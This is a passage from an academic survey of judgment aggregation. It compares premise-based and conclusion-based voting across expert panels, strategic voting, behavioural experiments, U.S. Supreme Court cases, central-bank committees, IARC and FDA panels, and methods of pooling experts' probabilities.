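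Hartmann and colleagues also consider cases where one kind of mistake is worse than the other. In their example, a city council should fund a new harbour if and only if there is enough demand and the harbour won't badly affect a nearby marine reserve. The council can reconsider a refusal later, but it cannot easily undo a finished harbour. They score a correct decision as 1, a wrong refusal as 0 and a wrong approval as −0.5 or −1. With eleven members, a competence of 70 per cent and a 70 per cent chance that each premise is true, premise voting still has the highest expected score.

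This finding is less robust than claimed. Suppose each of the eleven members judges a premise correctly 60 per cent of the time, and each premise is true half the time. Premise voting then gives slightly more correct verdicts than conclusion voting, 78.4 per cent against 77.6. But it wrongly approves a project in 11 per cent of cases, against 1.5 per cent for conclusion voting. If a correct verdict scores 1, a wrong rejection 0 and a wrong approval −1, the expected score is 0.68 for premise voting and 0.76 for conclusion voting. Conclusion voting is still ahead if a wrong approval scores −0.5. Someone who worries about wrong approvals and doubts the panel's competence therefore has a reason to prefer conclusion voting.

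### Members who vote with the outcome in mind

So far, members have voted according to their own judgments, but those who care only about reaching the right result may do better by voting differently. Suppose a large panel votes directly on a conclusion that requires two premises, and each member has a 60 per cent chance of judging each premise correctly. About 36 per cent of members will believe the conclusion if it is true, and about 24 per cent will if one premise is false. One member's vote matters only if the others split evenly, which is far more likely when the conclusion is true. A member who doubts one premise might therefore reason that, if their vote matters, they are probably wrong and should vote yes.

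If everybody reasoned like this and always voted yes, the vote would be useless. But suppose that members who accept both premises vote yes, those who accept neither vote no, and those who accept only one premise vote yes 40 per cent of the time. The expected share of yes votes is then 55 per cent if both premises are true, 45 per cent if one is true and 35 per cent if neither is. A large enough panel will almost always be right in all three cases, although its members are well below the 0.71 threshold.

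De Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, study panels whose members all want to decide correctly, receive independent and imperfect evidence on each premise, and vote strategically. They prove that conclusion voting almost always approaches full accuracy in large panels, so premise voting can offer only a marginal gain. Their proof relies on McLennan's earlier theorem that when members share an aim, the best strategy they could all adopt is also an equilibrium, meaning that no member would gain by departing from it alone.

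For panels of any size, they prove that premise voting can do at least as well as conclusion voting, and they give a case in which it does strictly better. Members can reproduce any result of conclusion voting by voting on the premises. Anyone who would have voted yes submits a fixed set of answers that implies yes, and anyone who would have voted no submits a set that implies no. The argument is sound, but in such an equilibrium the premise votes record only how each member would have voted on the conclusion. A member who believes that the candidate teaches well and does weak research might vote against her on both. Pettit's main reason for voting on the premises was to show why the panel decided as it did, and the published votes would no longer do that.

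The result also concerns what members could achieve if they settled on a good equilibrium. De Clippel and Eliaz think the best equilibria may stand out enough for members to find them. That seems optimistic for a panel that meets once, especially if its members have to work out how often to vote against their own opinion. De Clippel and Eliaz also leave out the discussion that most panels have before voting.

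Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2014), in *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth*, ask which voting rules make full use of members' private information when everyone wants the group's judgments to be true. They find that in some but not all cases the panel should use a quota rule, which accepts a proposition if its share of yes votes exceeds a set level. De Clippel and Eliaz object that whoever designs such a rule must know exactly how reliable the members' evidence is, and would need new quotas whenever the situation changed. They prefer to keep a simple rule and let members adapt their votes.

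### When mistakes overlap

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that a member's mistakes on different premises are unrelated. The conflict disappears if every member is either right about both premises or wrong about both, and partial overlap in mistakes reduces it proportionally. A true two-premise conclusion wins a majority in a large panel if more than half the members are right about both premises. At a competence of 60 per cent, this requires a correlation of at least 0.58 between being right about one premise and being right about the other. The required correlation falls to 0.34 at 65 per cent and 0.05 at 70 per cent.

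The difference can be large for long arguments. Suppose that 60 per cent of experts understand and accept all six steps of a true argument, while the other 40 per cent guess at random on each step. Average competence on each premise is 80 per cent, the same as for the eleven experts above. But about 61 per cent of these experts accept the conclusion, against 26 per cent when each expert has an independent 80 per cent chance of judging each premise correctly. The threshold of 0.89 therefore doesn't apply to a panel in which only some people understand the whole argument.

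This kind of overlap matters much less for false conclusions in large panels. If a premise is false and every member is right about it more than half the time, a majority will probably reject it. Those members must also reject the conclusion, however their other opinions are connected.

Hartmann and colleagues test a different kind of connection, in which the premises tend to be true or false together. They find only modest effects, though giving the conclusion slightly more weight helps when members are weak. They mention that members might reason backwards from the conclusion to the premises, but their test does not capture this because each member's mistakes remain independent once the truth of the premises is fixed.

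Shared mistakes are a more serious problem, and they weaken premise voting in particular, because its advantage comes entirely from majorities being more reliable than individuals. If all members make the same mistakes, the panel is no better than one person, and both procedures give that person's verdict. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that the jury theorem still holds when common opinion leaders have some influence, as long as it isn't overwhelming.

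Suppose that the published evidence on a premise is sound 80 per cent of the time, and that members who read it are right 67.5 per cent of the time when it is sound and 30 per cent of the time when it is misleading. Average competence is still 60 per cent, but a majority of even a huge panel is right about a premise only about 80 per cent of the time. If the evidence misleads on each premise independently, premise voting accepts a true two-premise conclusion 64 per cent of the time and a true six-premise conclusion only 26 per cent of the time. Without the shared mistakes, both figures would approach 100 per cent as the panel grew.

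Panels of AI models can have this problem too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families made such similar mistakes in judging the relations between short texts that together they were worth only about two independent votes. Nine human experts whose mistakes overlapped that much would resemble the three-member panel in the table more than the eleven-member one. At 60 per cent competence, conclusion voting would then be more accurate unless each premise was clearly more likely than not to be true.

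## How voters and working panels behave under each rule

Most of the accuracy figures assume that members report what they believe. The models that drop this assumption still assume that all members want the panel to get the answer right. On many panels, though, members have already made up their minds and want the panel to side with them. The choice of procedure then affects whether they have a reason to hide what they think.

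### Why a judge might lie about a premise

In the contract case, honest premise voting makes the defendant liable, although judges 2 and 3 think he is not. Judge 2, who accepts the obligation (P) but not the breach (Q), can prevent this by voting against P, which then has only judge 1's support. Judge 3 can do the same by voting against Q. If the court votes only on liability, neither gains by lying, because an honest "no" best serves their aim.

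In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List show that if judge 2 cares only about the verdict, voting against both premises never gives him a worse result than voting honestly, however his colleagues vote, and sometimes gives him a better one. He doesn't need to guess their votes, so lying is much easier for him than for the expert on the GDP panel, who had to work out exactly which figure to report.

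Dietrich and List separate the opportunity to manipulate a vote, which depends only on the voting rule, from the incentive to do so, which also depends on what members want. They distinguish outcome-oriented members, who care only that the panel's conclusion matches their own, from reason-oriented members, who care only that its findings on the premises match theirs. Premise voting gives reason-oriented members no incentive to lie. If judge 2 wants the court to recognize the obligation, perhaps because the finding will guide later cases, voting against it would only make that finding less likely.

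If all three judges are outcome-oriented, they have an incentive to vote like this:

| | P: obligation | Q: breach | Verdict the judge wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Liable |
| Judge 2 | No (believes yes) | No | Not liable |
| Judge 3 | No | No (believes yes) | Not liable |
| Court | No | No | Not liable |

A vote on liability would have produced the same verdict. Dietrich and List prove that this holds for conjunctive and disjunctive arguments in general. If members are outcome-oriented and choose the strategy that can never hurt them, every premise gets exactly as many votes as the conclusion has supporters, so the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures always reach the same conclusion.

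This would remove both main advantages of premise voting. The court would announce that there was no obligation and no breach, although most of its members believe the opposite on each point, so anyone who challenged its reasons would be arguing against views that the majority does not hold. Premise voting would also lose its advantage in accuracy. If the 101 members with 60 per cent competence are certain of their own verdicts and vote to secure them, the panel accepts a true conclusion only 0.2 per cent of the time under premise voting, the same as under conclusion voting, instead of 96 per cent.

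The result can change even if only some members lie. In the panel of 101 experts described at the beginning, 67 accept P, and 33 of them do not accept Q. If 17 of those 33 vote against P, it fails. Only members who reject the conclusion have a reason to lie in a conjunctive argument, while in a disjunctive one only members who accept the conclusion do. For example, Judge A in the criminal appeal might vote that the jury was improperly selected, which he doesn't believe, to make sure that the prisoner gets a new trial.

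Conclusion voting is safe from this only if members want the panel's conclusion to match their own. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil-company owner on a panel that must decide whether carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming. He may believe that they do but want the panel to say otherwise, because its answer will determine his taxes. He has a reason to lie under either procedure, and the remedy is to keep him off the panel. Even when conclusion voting gives members no reason to lie, it is not an exception to the general theorem on manipulation, because it leaves the premises undecided.

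Dietrich and List say that whether a given panel's members care about reasons or outcomes is an empirical question. They note that deliberative democrats tend to expect members to care about reasons, while economists tend to expect them to care about outcomes. The panel's working methods probably matter too, because a judge who has to sign an opinion denying an obligation he plainly believes in risks embarrassment that a reviewer ticking boxes anonymously does not.

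### Which procedure people prefer

Psychologists have also tested which procedure people think a divided group should use. Bonnefon reported the first such experiment in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions* (2007). The 1,092 participants read about seven administrators who had to decide whether to move an employee to a new position that required someone young and trilingual. Four of the seven thought she was young, four thought she was trilingual, and only two thought she was both. Participants read a description of each procedure and rated which they agreed with more, on a scale from 1 (definitely the vote on the whole profile) to 5 (definitely the separate votes).

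Bonnefon varied the position's desirability and its second requirement between groups. The position was either much coveted or one that nobody wanted. The second requirement was either speaking three languages or having strong experience managing a team, which young people seldom have.

| Position | Requirements | Average rating | Preferred voting on the premises (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Young and trilingual | 2.6 | 35% |
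| Unwanted | Young and experienced | 2.8 | 42% |
| Coveted | Young and trilingual | 3.0 | 50% |
| Coveted | Young and experienced | 3.1 | 52% |

Support for premise voting rose when it gave the employee a good job and fell when it gave her a bad one. The difficulty of meeting both requirements had a smaller effect, accounting for about half a per cent of the variation in ratings. Which procedure participants found simpler was by far the strongest predictor. Most found the single vote simpler, and those who did tended to prefer it. But people may also call a procedure simpler because they already like it, so this result does not show that simplicity caused the preference.

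Bonnefon suggests that when few people can meet both requirements, panels settle for a candidate whom a majority judges to meet each one. This is understandable, but such a shortage is a reason to use conclusion voting, which is better at keeping out unqualified candidates.

A second pair of experiments tested whether the same person would change procedures when only the wording changed. In *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, Bonnefon (2009) asked 260 people to judge an employee whom four of seven experts had called competent, four had called motivated, and two had called both. Later in the session, the same people saw the same pattern of votes on whether an employee was incompetent and unmotivated. In the first case, 61 per cent followed the majorities on the premises and found the employee competent and motivated, but only 45 per cent followed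 them when that meant finding the employee incompetent and unmotivated.

The other experiment, with 244 new participants, asked whether an employee was competent *or* motivated. Three of the seven experts accepted each description, and five accepted at least one. Here 57 per cent followed the vote on the conclusion in the positive version, and 44 per cent did so when the words were "incompetent or unmotivated". Put in terms of who benefits, the four results are much alike:

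| Question | Procedure that favours the employee | Chose the favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Competent and motivated? | Premise voting | 61% |
| Incompetent and unmotivated? | Conclusion voting | 55% |
| Competent or motivated? | Conclusion voting | 57% |
| Incompetent or unmotivated? | Premise voting | 56% |

So a modest majority chose whichever procedure spared the employee, and few people seem to have had a firm view about the procedures themselves. The effect is not large, and the participants were acquaintances of psychology students who had no incentive for their answers. They all saw the positive version first, though Bonnefon thinks the order is unlikely to explain the result.

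Bonnefon's later review, *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists* (2011), interprets these results more charitably. People may pick the procedure that best avoids the mistake they fear most, such as wrongly calling a competent person incompetent. That would match Miyashita's result on which procedure prevents which kind of mistake. But Bonnefon leaves open whether people reason this way deliberately or merely react to the wording. He also mentions that, while he was piloting materials, many people could not apply the premise-based procedure correctly when told to.

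The same review describes older research on juries that is more favorable to working through the premises. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington reported in 1983 that juries that first tried to agree on the facts worked more carefully and were more satisfied than juries that began with the verdict. Kameda found in 1991 that group members on the losing side accepted the decision more readily if the group had discussed the elements before anyone committed to a verdict. These findings concern the order of discussion, and a jury can discuss the facts first and still vote only on guilt.

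In *Procedural preferences between majority and supermajority rules in judgment aggregation*, Sekiguchi showed members of a Japanese survey panel a group whose majority judgments contradicted each other and asked them to evaluate premise voting, conclusion voting and a supermajority rule. They were more likely to favour the supermajority rule when it produced a different outcome from both other rules. Sekiguchi takes this to mean that people see the point of a supermajority but prefer simple majorities when the extra requirement does not change the outcome.

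Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, studied arguments that defeat one another. For example, a witness says he saw the suspect, but it was dark, so he may have been mistaken. They compared a rule that follows the largest group on each argument with one that never adopts a judgment contradicting a member's own. Participants generally favoured the first rule, though less strongly in some conditions. The experiment did not compare premise voting with conclusion voting, but its result suggests that people may resist a rule that lets a few dissenters keep a panel undecided.

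None of these experiments put participants on a panel with something at stake, so they do not measure how often members would vote against their beliefs.

### Conflicts on the U.S. Supreme Court

Courts supply the best records of the conflict because judges publish their views on each issue as well as their votes. *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), from which Porello took his three votes, is a clear case. A prisoner had confessed a murder to a fellow inmate, an informant who had offered to protect him from other prisoners. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the confession was coerced, whether using a coerced confession at trial can ever be a harmless error, and whether it was harmless here. The prisoner should get a new trial if the confession was coerced and using it was not a harmless error.

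| Justices | Coerced? | Can such an error be harmless? | Harmless here? | New trial, on their own views? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Souter | No | Yes | No stated view | No |
| Majority | Yes, 5–4 | Yes, 5–4 | No, 5–3 | No, 5–4 |

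The majorities on the issues imply a new trial, but only four justices reached that result by their own reasoning. The Court ordered one because Justice Kennedy set aside his view that the confession was not coerced and accepted the contrary finding of five colleagues. Without his switch, a 5–4 majority would have let the conviction stand. Kennedy explained that he wanted to give the Arizona court a clear mandate. His vote is the reverse of the manipulation that Dietrich and List describe, since he supported a verdict he disagreed with so that it would match the Court's findings.

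In *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949), the Court instead followed the majority on the outcome. Congress had allowed residents of the District of Columbia to bring certain lawsuits in federal courts, and the justices had to decide whether Congress had the power to do so. Three thought that its authority over the District was enough. Two rejected that ground but thought that the District counted as a state for this purpose. Four rejected both grounds. The Court therefore upheld the law by five votes to four, although premise voting would have struck it down, because six justices rejected the first ground and seven the second.

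*Tidewater* is closer to the Court's normal practice. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, a study of how later courts treat such decisions, reports that legal scholars have identified scores of dilemmas on the Supreme Court. In every one, lawyers have taken the Court's judgment to be the one most justices voted for, whatever the majorities on the issues implied. This holds for *Fulminante* too, because Kennedy's switch produced five votes for a new trial. In effect, the Court uses the conclusion-based procedure, but any justice may choose to be bound by the majorities on the issues.

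The scholars found these cases by searching for decisions in which no single opinion had the support of a majority. That is a sensible place to look, but it makes the count a poor guide to how common the conflict is in ordinary decisions. The count also cannot be compared directly with the 9 to 25 per cent that List calculated for evenly spread opinions, because the justices' opinions are not evenly spread and not all of their cases depend on two premises.

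*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* also distinguishes "sharp" dilemmas, in which a majority rejects each reason for the judgment, from "fuzzy" ones, in which no reason has a majority because some members say nothing about it. For example, if one of three judges supports a ruling for one reason, another supports it for a second reason without mentioning the first, and the third rejects both reasons, the ruling has a majority but neither reason does. An expert panel can easily produce a fuzzy dilemma if members comment only on the parts they know. The panel would need to ask every member about every premise to tell whether the conflict is real.

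In such cases the decision is less useful as a precedent. A lower court needs to know the reason for a ruling to apply it, and scholars who tracked the later treatment of these cases uniformly found that they confused the courts. This supports Pettit's claim that a bare verdict leaves others with little to reason from, but not his further claim that a group in this position behaves like a single rational agent. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* concludes that the Court's dilemmas reveal no attitudes beyond those of its members, only the limits of majority voting as a way of combining them.

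*More votes, more irrationality* (2019), an article in the *American Journal of Jurisprudence*, reviews the debate and defends voting on the outcome on pragmatic grounds, though a large body of work favours voting on the reasons.

### Central-bank committees

Economists have asked whether the same problem arises in committees that set interest rates, whose members estimate quantities such as inflation and then choose a rate that depends on those estimates. In *The Discursive Dilemma in Monetary Policy* (2010), Carl Andreas Claussen and Øistein Røisland work out when voting on the estimates and voting on the rate give different results. They had argued in an earlier paper that, with majority voting or averaging, the two methods are certain to agree only under restrictive assumptions about how the decision depends on the estimates.

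Suppose three committee members agree to follow the rule that economist John Taylor proposed in 1993. It sets the interest rate at 1 plus 1.5 times inflation plus half the output gap, the percentage by which the economy is producing above or below its normal capacity.

| | Inflation | Output gap | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3% | 1% | 6.0% |
| Member 2 | 3% | −1% | 5.0% |
| Member 3 | 2% | 1% | 4.5% |
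| Median | 3% | 1% | 5.0% |

If the committee votes on the rate, the middle proposal of 5 per cent can win a majority against any other. If it first adopts the median views on inflation and the output gap, the rule gives 6 per cent, which only member 1 wants. The same pattern appeared with the three judges. Here the two results differ by one percentage point, four times the usual central bank move of a quarter point.

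Averaging works better here than it did for GDP. Taylor's rule only adds up multiples of the estimates, so applying it to the average estimates gives exactly the average of the members' rates, about 5.17 per cent. This may not hold if members also disagree about the rule. If one member thinks the output gap is 2 and should have a weight of 0.5, and another thinks it is 0 and should have a weight of 1.5, multiplying their average gap by their average weight adds 1 point to the rate. Their own calculations add 1 point and nothing, an average of half a point.

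In practice, the committees vote on the rate. Each member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has one vote, and the Bank also publishes a forecast on the committee's behalf. At the U.S. Federal Reserve, policymakers regularly submit projections for growth, unemployment and inflation, along with the interest rate they consider appropriate, and the Fed publishes the median of each. Those medians may come from different people, so together they may not match any one member's view of the economy.

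This shows only that a conflict is possible. Taylor's rule binds neither committee, and members who agree about inflation may want different rates because they differ on how quickly policy works or how much unemployment to tolerate. Without an agreed connection rule, a set of medians and a vote on the rate cannot strictly contradict each other. To vote on the premises, a committee would first have to agree on a model of the economy, which is a good practical reason to vote on the rate instead.

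### The IARC's published scheme

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, does have a connection rule. Its Monographs programme convenes working groups of scientists to judge whether chemicals and other agents can cause cancer. Under the programme's 2019 Preamble, a group separately grades studies of cancer in humans, studies of cancer in laboratory animals, and evidence about mechanisms, meaning whether the agent acts in the body as known carcinogens do. It then combines the three grades by a published scheme.

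An agent goes into Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", if there is sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in humans, or sufficient evidence in animals together with strong evidence of a carcinogenic mechanism in people exposed to it. An agent usually reaches Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic", by meeting at least two of three criteria, at least one of which must involve humans or human cells: limited evidence of cancer in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong mechanistic evidence. An agent that meets only one normally goes into Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic".

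This is the premise-based procedure applied to grades instead of yes-or-no answers. Its main attraction, which Pettit describes, is that anyone who thinks a classification is wrong can see which stream it rests on and dispute that stream's grade.

The scheme does not prevent the conflict, because the main test for Group 2A, like the test for Miyashita's proposal, requires two of three criteria to be met. If two of five members think an agent meets all three criteria and the other three each think it meets a different one, every criterion passes by three votes to two. The agent then goes into Group 2A, although three of the five members would have put it in Group 2B. The conflict can also run the other way, so readers cannot assume that the scheme always makes a classification easier or harder to reach.

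The IARC has two safeguards that a simple vote on the premises lacks. Working groups aim for consensus, which the Preamble describes as broad agreement and not necessarily unanimity, and the chair may poll members when it is unclear whether they have reached it. The whole group also adopts the overall classification, so members can see what result the grades will probably produce. A scientist who dislikes that result can then try to reopen a grade, for good reasons or strategic ones. The IARC also bars people with conflicts of interest from the group, which excludes the oil-company owner but not a scientist who simply feels strongly about the agent.

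The Monographs normally give the group's grade for each stream of evidence without listing how each member would have graded it. Readers can see how a classification follows from the grades, but not whether most members would have reached it on their own. If the conflict arose at the IARC too, the published record could hardly reveal it.

### Separate votes at the FDA

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside experts on some drugs and medical devices. Its device panels have commonly voted on three questions: whether there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe, whether there is reasonable assurance that it is effective, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Drug committees answer questions written for each meeting, often on the same three issues. The votes are advisory, and the FDA makes the decision.

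Under the FDA's procedure, members vote on the premises and on something close to the conclusion, and nobody derives one from the other. They vote simultaneously, then state their votes and reasons for the record, so any conflict would be visible. The practice is therefore closer to publishing the split than to either standard procedure.

A panel's answers to related questions are often consistent. In June 2024, a committee considered MDMA combined with psychotherapy as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. It voted 9–2 that the data did not show the treatment to be effective, and 10–1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks.

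In October 2014, a device panel considered the Watchman, an implant that closes off a small pouch in the heart where clots can form, as an alternative to long-term blood thinners. The panel voted 12–0 that the device was safe and 7–6 that there was no reasonable assurance that it was effective, but then voted 6–5, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks.

This apparent case of the discursive dilemma seems to have another explanation. Everyone accepted the device's safety, so effectiveness was the only premise in dispute, and members who vote consistently cannot produce the dilemma when they disagree on only one premise. Effectiveness drew 13 votes, against 12 on the other questions, because the chair broke a 6–6 tie. The same six people could have voted yes on both effectiveness and the conclusion. The majority would then have changed only because the chair voted on effectiveness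 and a member abstained on the conclusion.

Members could also have answered the two questions differently without contradicting themselves. "Reasonable assurance" is a standard of proof, while a comparison of benefits and risks may favour a device whose benefit is likely but not yet well established, especially for patients who cannot take the alternative. The FDA does not require panels to find a device effective before judging that its benefits outweigh its risks, so the Watchman votes show that the panel was divided over how much proof to demand. The FDA approved the device in March 2015.

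## When experts give probabilities instead of votes

A yes-or-no vote, like those on the Watchman, doesn't record whether a member thinks a claim barely likely or almost certain. Panels can ask for probabilities instead, but must then decide how to pool them, or combine them into one. Probabilities also show that a panel can accept every step of an argument and reject its conclusion for a reason unrelated to voting.

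### Doubts that add up within one person

Suppose an argument has six steps. An expert gives the first an 80 per cent chance of being true, and gives each later step 80 per cent assuming the earlier ones are true. Her probability that all six are true should be 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. If she votes yes only on what she thinks more likely than not, she accepts all six steps and rejects the conclusion. A panel of a hundred experts with the same probabilities would unanimously do the same.

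The discursive dilemma arises between members who disagree, whereas this expert's conflict exists in a panel of one.

A panel can tell from its ballots which conflict it has. In the discursive dilemma, everyone who rejects the conclusion also rejects at least one premise. If members accept every premise but still reject the conclusion, their doubts about the individual premises have combined into enough doubt to reject it. A panel can have both conflicts at once.

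Multiplying the probabilities is correct only because the expert gives each one on the assumption that the earlier steps are true. If she gave each step 80 per cent without that assumption, her probability that all six are true could be anything from zero to 80 per cent, depending on how the steps are related.

David Makinson described a similar problem, the preface paradox, in 1965. An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one, but she knows that long books usually contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that some probably remain. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet she seems reasonable. If the book makes 300 claims and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 5 per cent.

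The two conflicts nevertheless have a common structure, which Douven and Romeijn make precise in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*. In the lottery paradox, each ticket in a large lottery will almost certainly lose, but it cannot be right to conclude that they all will. If ten experts each expect a different one of ten tickets to win, their vote shares behave exactly like probabilities, since 90 per cent of them accept that any given ticket will lose and none accepts that all ten will. The ten experts who each rejected a different premise were split in the same way.

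Douven and Romeijn use this parallel to extend List and Pettit's impossibility theorem to rules that look at the votes on several propositions at once. Suppose a panel's five members all hold different views and vote on enough propositions to tell those views apart. The panel's rule depends only on the formal pattern of the votes, and under it the panel accepts a proposition that only member 5 rejects. The panel must then also accept the proposition that only member 1 rejects, and the same goes for members 2, 3 and 4. Every member rejects one of these five propositions, so if the panel also accepts whatever they jointly imply, it accepts a contradiction. A panel can avoid this by treating some propositions as premises because of what they are about, which is not a formal feature of the votes.

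People who judge a conclusion directly often fail to account for how their doubts about each step combine. In experiments Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, most participants would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red than on drawing one once from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins 48 per cent of the time and the second 50. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda, and 85 per cent of participants thought it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. An expert who makes this mistake will give a conclusion a higher probability than the product of the probabilities she gives its steps, and no method of pooling will correct that.

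### Averaging the steps or averaging the conclusions

Even if every expert multiplies correctly, the panel can still get two answers. Here, two experts judge an argument with two steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2, if step 1 is true | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Expert 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

Averaging the steps and multiplying the results gives 0.25. Averaging the experts' own conclusions gives 0.41. If *x* and *y* are an expert's answers on the two steps, and a bar marks the panel's average, then

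$$\overline{xy} = \bar{x}\,\bar{y} + \operatorname{cov}(x,y).$$

The last term is the covariance of the answers. Each expert's distance from the average on step 1 is multiplied by the same expert's distance from the average on step 2, and these products are averaged over the panel. Expert 1 is 0.4 above the average on both steps and expert 2 is 0.4 below it on both, so each product is 0.16. Their average is therefore also 0.16, which is the gap between 0.41 and 0.25.

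The gap reverses if the experts doubt different steps. Suppose one gives the two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.5, and their product is 0.25. But each expert gives the conclusion a probability of 0.09, so the panel's figure is nearly three times what both members believe. The same problem arose when the drug committee approved a drug that all its members rejected.

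Longer chains of steps widen the gap between averaging the experts' conclusions and multiplying their average probabilities for each step. In a six-step chain, if one expert gives every step 0.9 and another gives every step 0.1, their conclusions average about 27 per cent, while multiplying the average steps gives 1.6 per cent. If six specialists each give a different step 0.1 and the other five steps 0.9, each puts the conclusion at about 6 per cent, but multiplying the average steps gives 20 per cent.

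Which figure is better depends on why the experts differ. If experts 1 and 2 hold rival theories, one of which is right, and nobody can tell which, the chance of the conclusion is half of 0.81 plus half of 0.01, or 0.41. If instead each step has a chance of 0.5, and one expert by temperament rates everything too likely and the other too unlikely, the right answer is 0.25. Averaging the conclusions then counts each expert's bias twice, once for each step. A panel cannot distinguish these cases from the two experts' answers alone, but it could look at their answers to unrelated questions, where a temperamental bias should also appear.

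### Why averaging whole distributions gives 0.41

The panel can also average the experts' probabilities for every possible outcome, which the literature calls linear pooling:

| | Both steps true | Only step 1 true | Step 1 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Expert 2 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The panel's probability for step 1 is 0.41 + 0.09, or 0.5, as before. But its probability for step 2 if step 1 is true is now 0.41/0.5, or 0.82, although the experts' answers to that question average 0.5. Averaging the outcomes weights each expert's conditional answer by the probability that the expert gave to step 1:

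$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.82.$$

In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) credit the general rule to Howard Raiffa and defend it with an example about a horse race. Daniel and Fang are equally good judges, but Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They then read in the newspaper that she won. Daniel's track record is now better than Fang's, so it seems right to give him more weight when they predict today's race. Similarly, if step 1 turns out to be true, expert 1 seems to deserve more weight, because expert 1 thought it more likely than expert 2 did.

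The rule violates external Bayesianity, the requirement that a panel get the same result whether it pools its opinions before or after its members take account of new evidence. If the experts first learned that step 1 was true and then averaged their views on step 2 with equal weights, they would get 0.5. Elkin and Pettigrew report a theorem by Albert Madansky that, for two people, linear pooling with fixed weights meets this requirement only if one person has all the weight, or they already agree on the evidence or on what follows from it. Because of the horse race, they doubt that the requirement is always desirable.

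Giving members more weight on the second step because they think the first is likely makes less sense when they are specialists. Suppose step 1 is that a virus escapes from a laboratory and step 2 is that it then spreads around the world. The panel's best authority on transmission trusts the laboratory and gives an escape only a 10 per cent chance, while her colleague gives it 90. Averaging their probabilities for the final outcome gives her estimate of transmission a tenth of the weight, because she doubted something outside her field. Linear pooling could give her more weight, but the same weight would apply to her estimate of an escape. A panel that wants to follow each specialist on her own step has to collect probabilities for the steps separately, combine them for each step, and multiply the results.

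### Medians and geometric means

Taking medians leaves no gap between the premise-based and conclusion-based results when the experts' answers are comonotonic, so that one expert gives the middle answer to everything. If a third expert joins experts 1 and 2 and answers 0.5 to both premises, the product of the medians and the median conclusion are both 0.25, while the average conclusion is 0.36.

But the median can do much worse than the average when experts doubt different steps. Here is the contract case in probabilities:

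| | Step 1 | Step 2, if step 1 is true | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Expert B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Expert C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

Multiplying the median probabilities for the two steps gives 0.81, nine times the median probability for the conclusion. With averages, the two figures are 0.40 and 0.33. Taking the median of every outcome does not help, because the medians for "both true", "only step 1 true" and "step 1 false" are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.10, which add up to 0.28 instead of 1.

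With two experts, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their answers. It appears to remove the gap. For experts 1 and 2, it gives 0.3 on each step, and so 0.09 for the chain, and the geometric mean of their conclusions is also 0.09. But the geometric mean of their probabilities that step 1 is false is 0.3 as well, and 0.3 and 0.3 do not add up to 1. Geometric pooling therefore rescales the results until they do, and the answer then depends on which set of outcomes the panel pools:

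| Outcomes pooled | Probability of both steps |
|---|---|
| True or false for each step, then multiply | 25% |
| Both steps true; not both | 17% |
| Both steps true; only step 1 true; step 1 false | 19% |

Elkin and Pettigrew show the same effect with a weather forecast. Two people agree that the chance of no rain is 50 per cent but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. If they pool geometrically over heavy rain, light rain and no rain, their joint probability of no rain rises to just over 51 per cent, although neither has given any reason to raise it. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) argues that extending geometric pooling beyond a single set of exclusive outcomes creates a dilemma, and recommends averaging instead. Averages do not depend on how finely the panel divides the outcomes.

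In return, geometric pooling satisfies external Bayesianity. In the last row of the table, the panel gives step 2 a probability of 0.5 if step 1 is true, so doubting step 1 doesn't reduce the weight of either expert's answer about step 2.

### When the experts agree that two steps are independent

Suppose now that experts 1 and 2 both regard the steps as independent, so that each would give step 2 the same probability whether or not step 1 was true. Linear pooling still gives a probability of 0.41 that both steps are true. The pooled probability of step 2 is 0.5 overall but 0.82 if step 1 is true. Under the pooled probabilities, step 1 is therefore strong evidence for step 2, although neither expert regards it as evidence at all.

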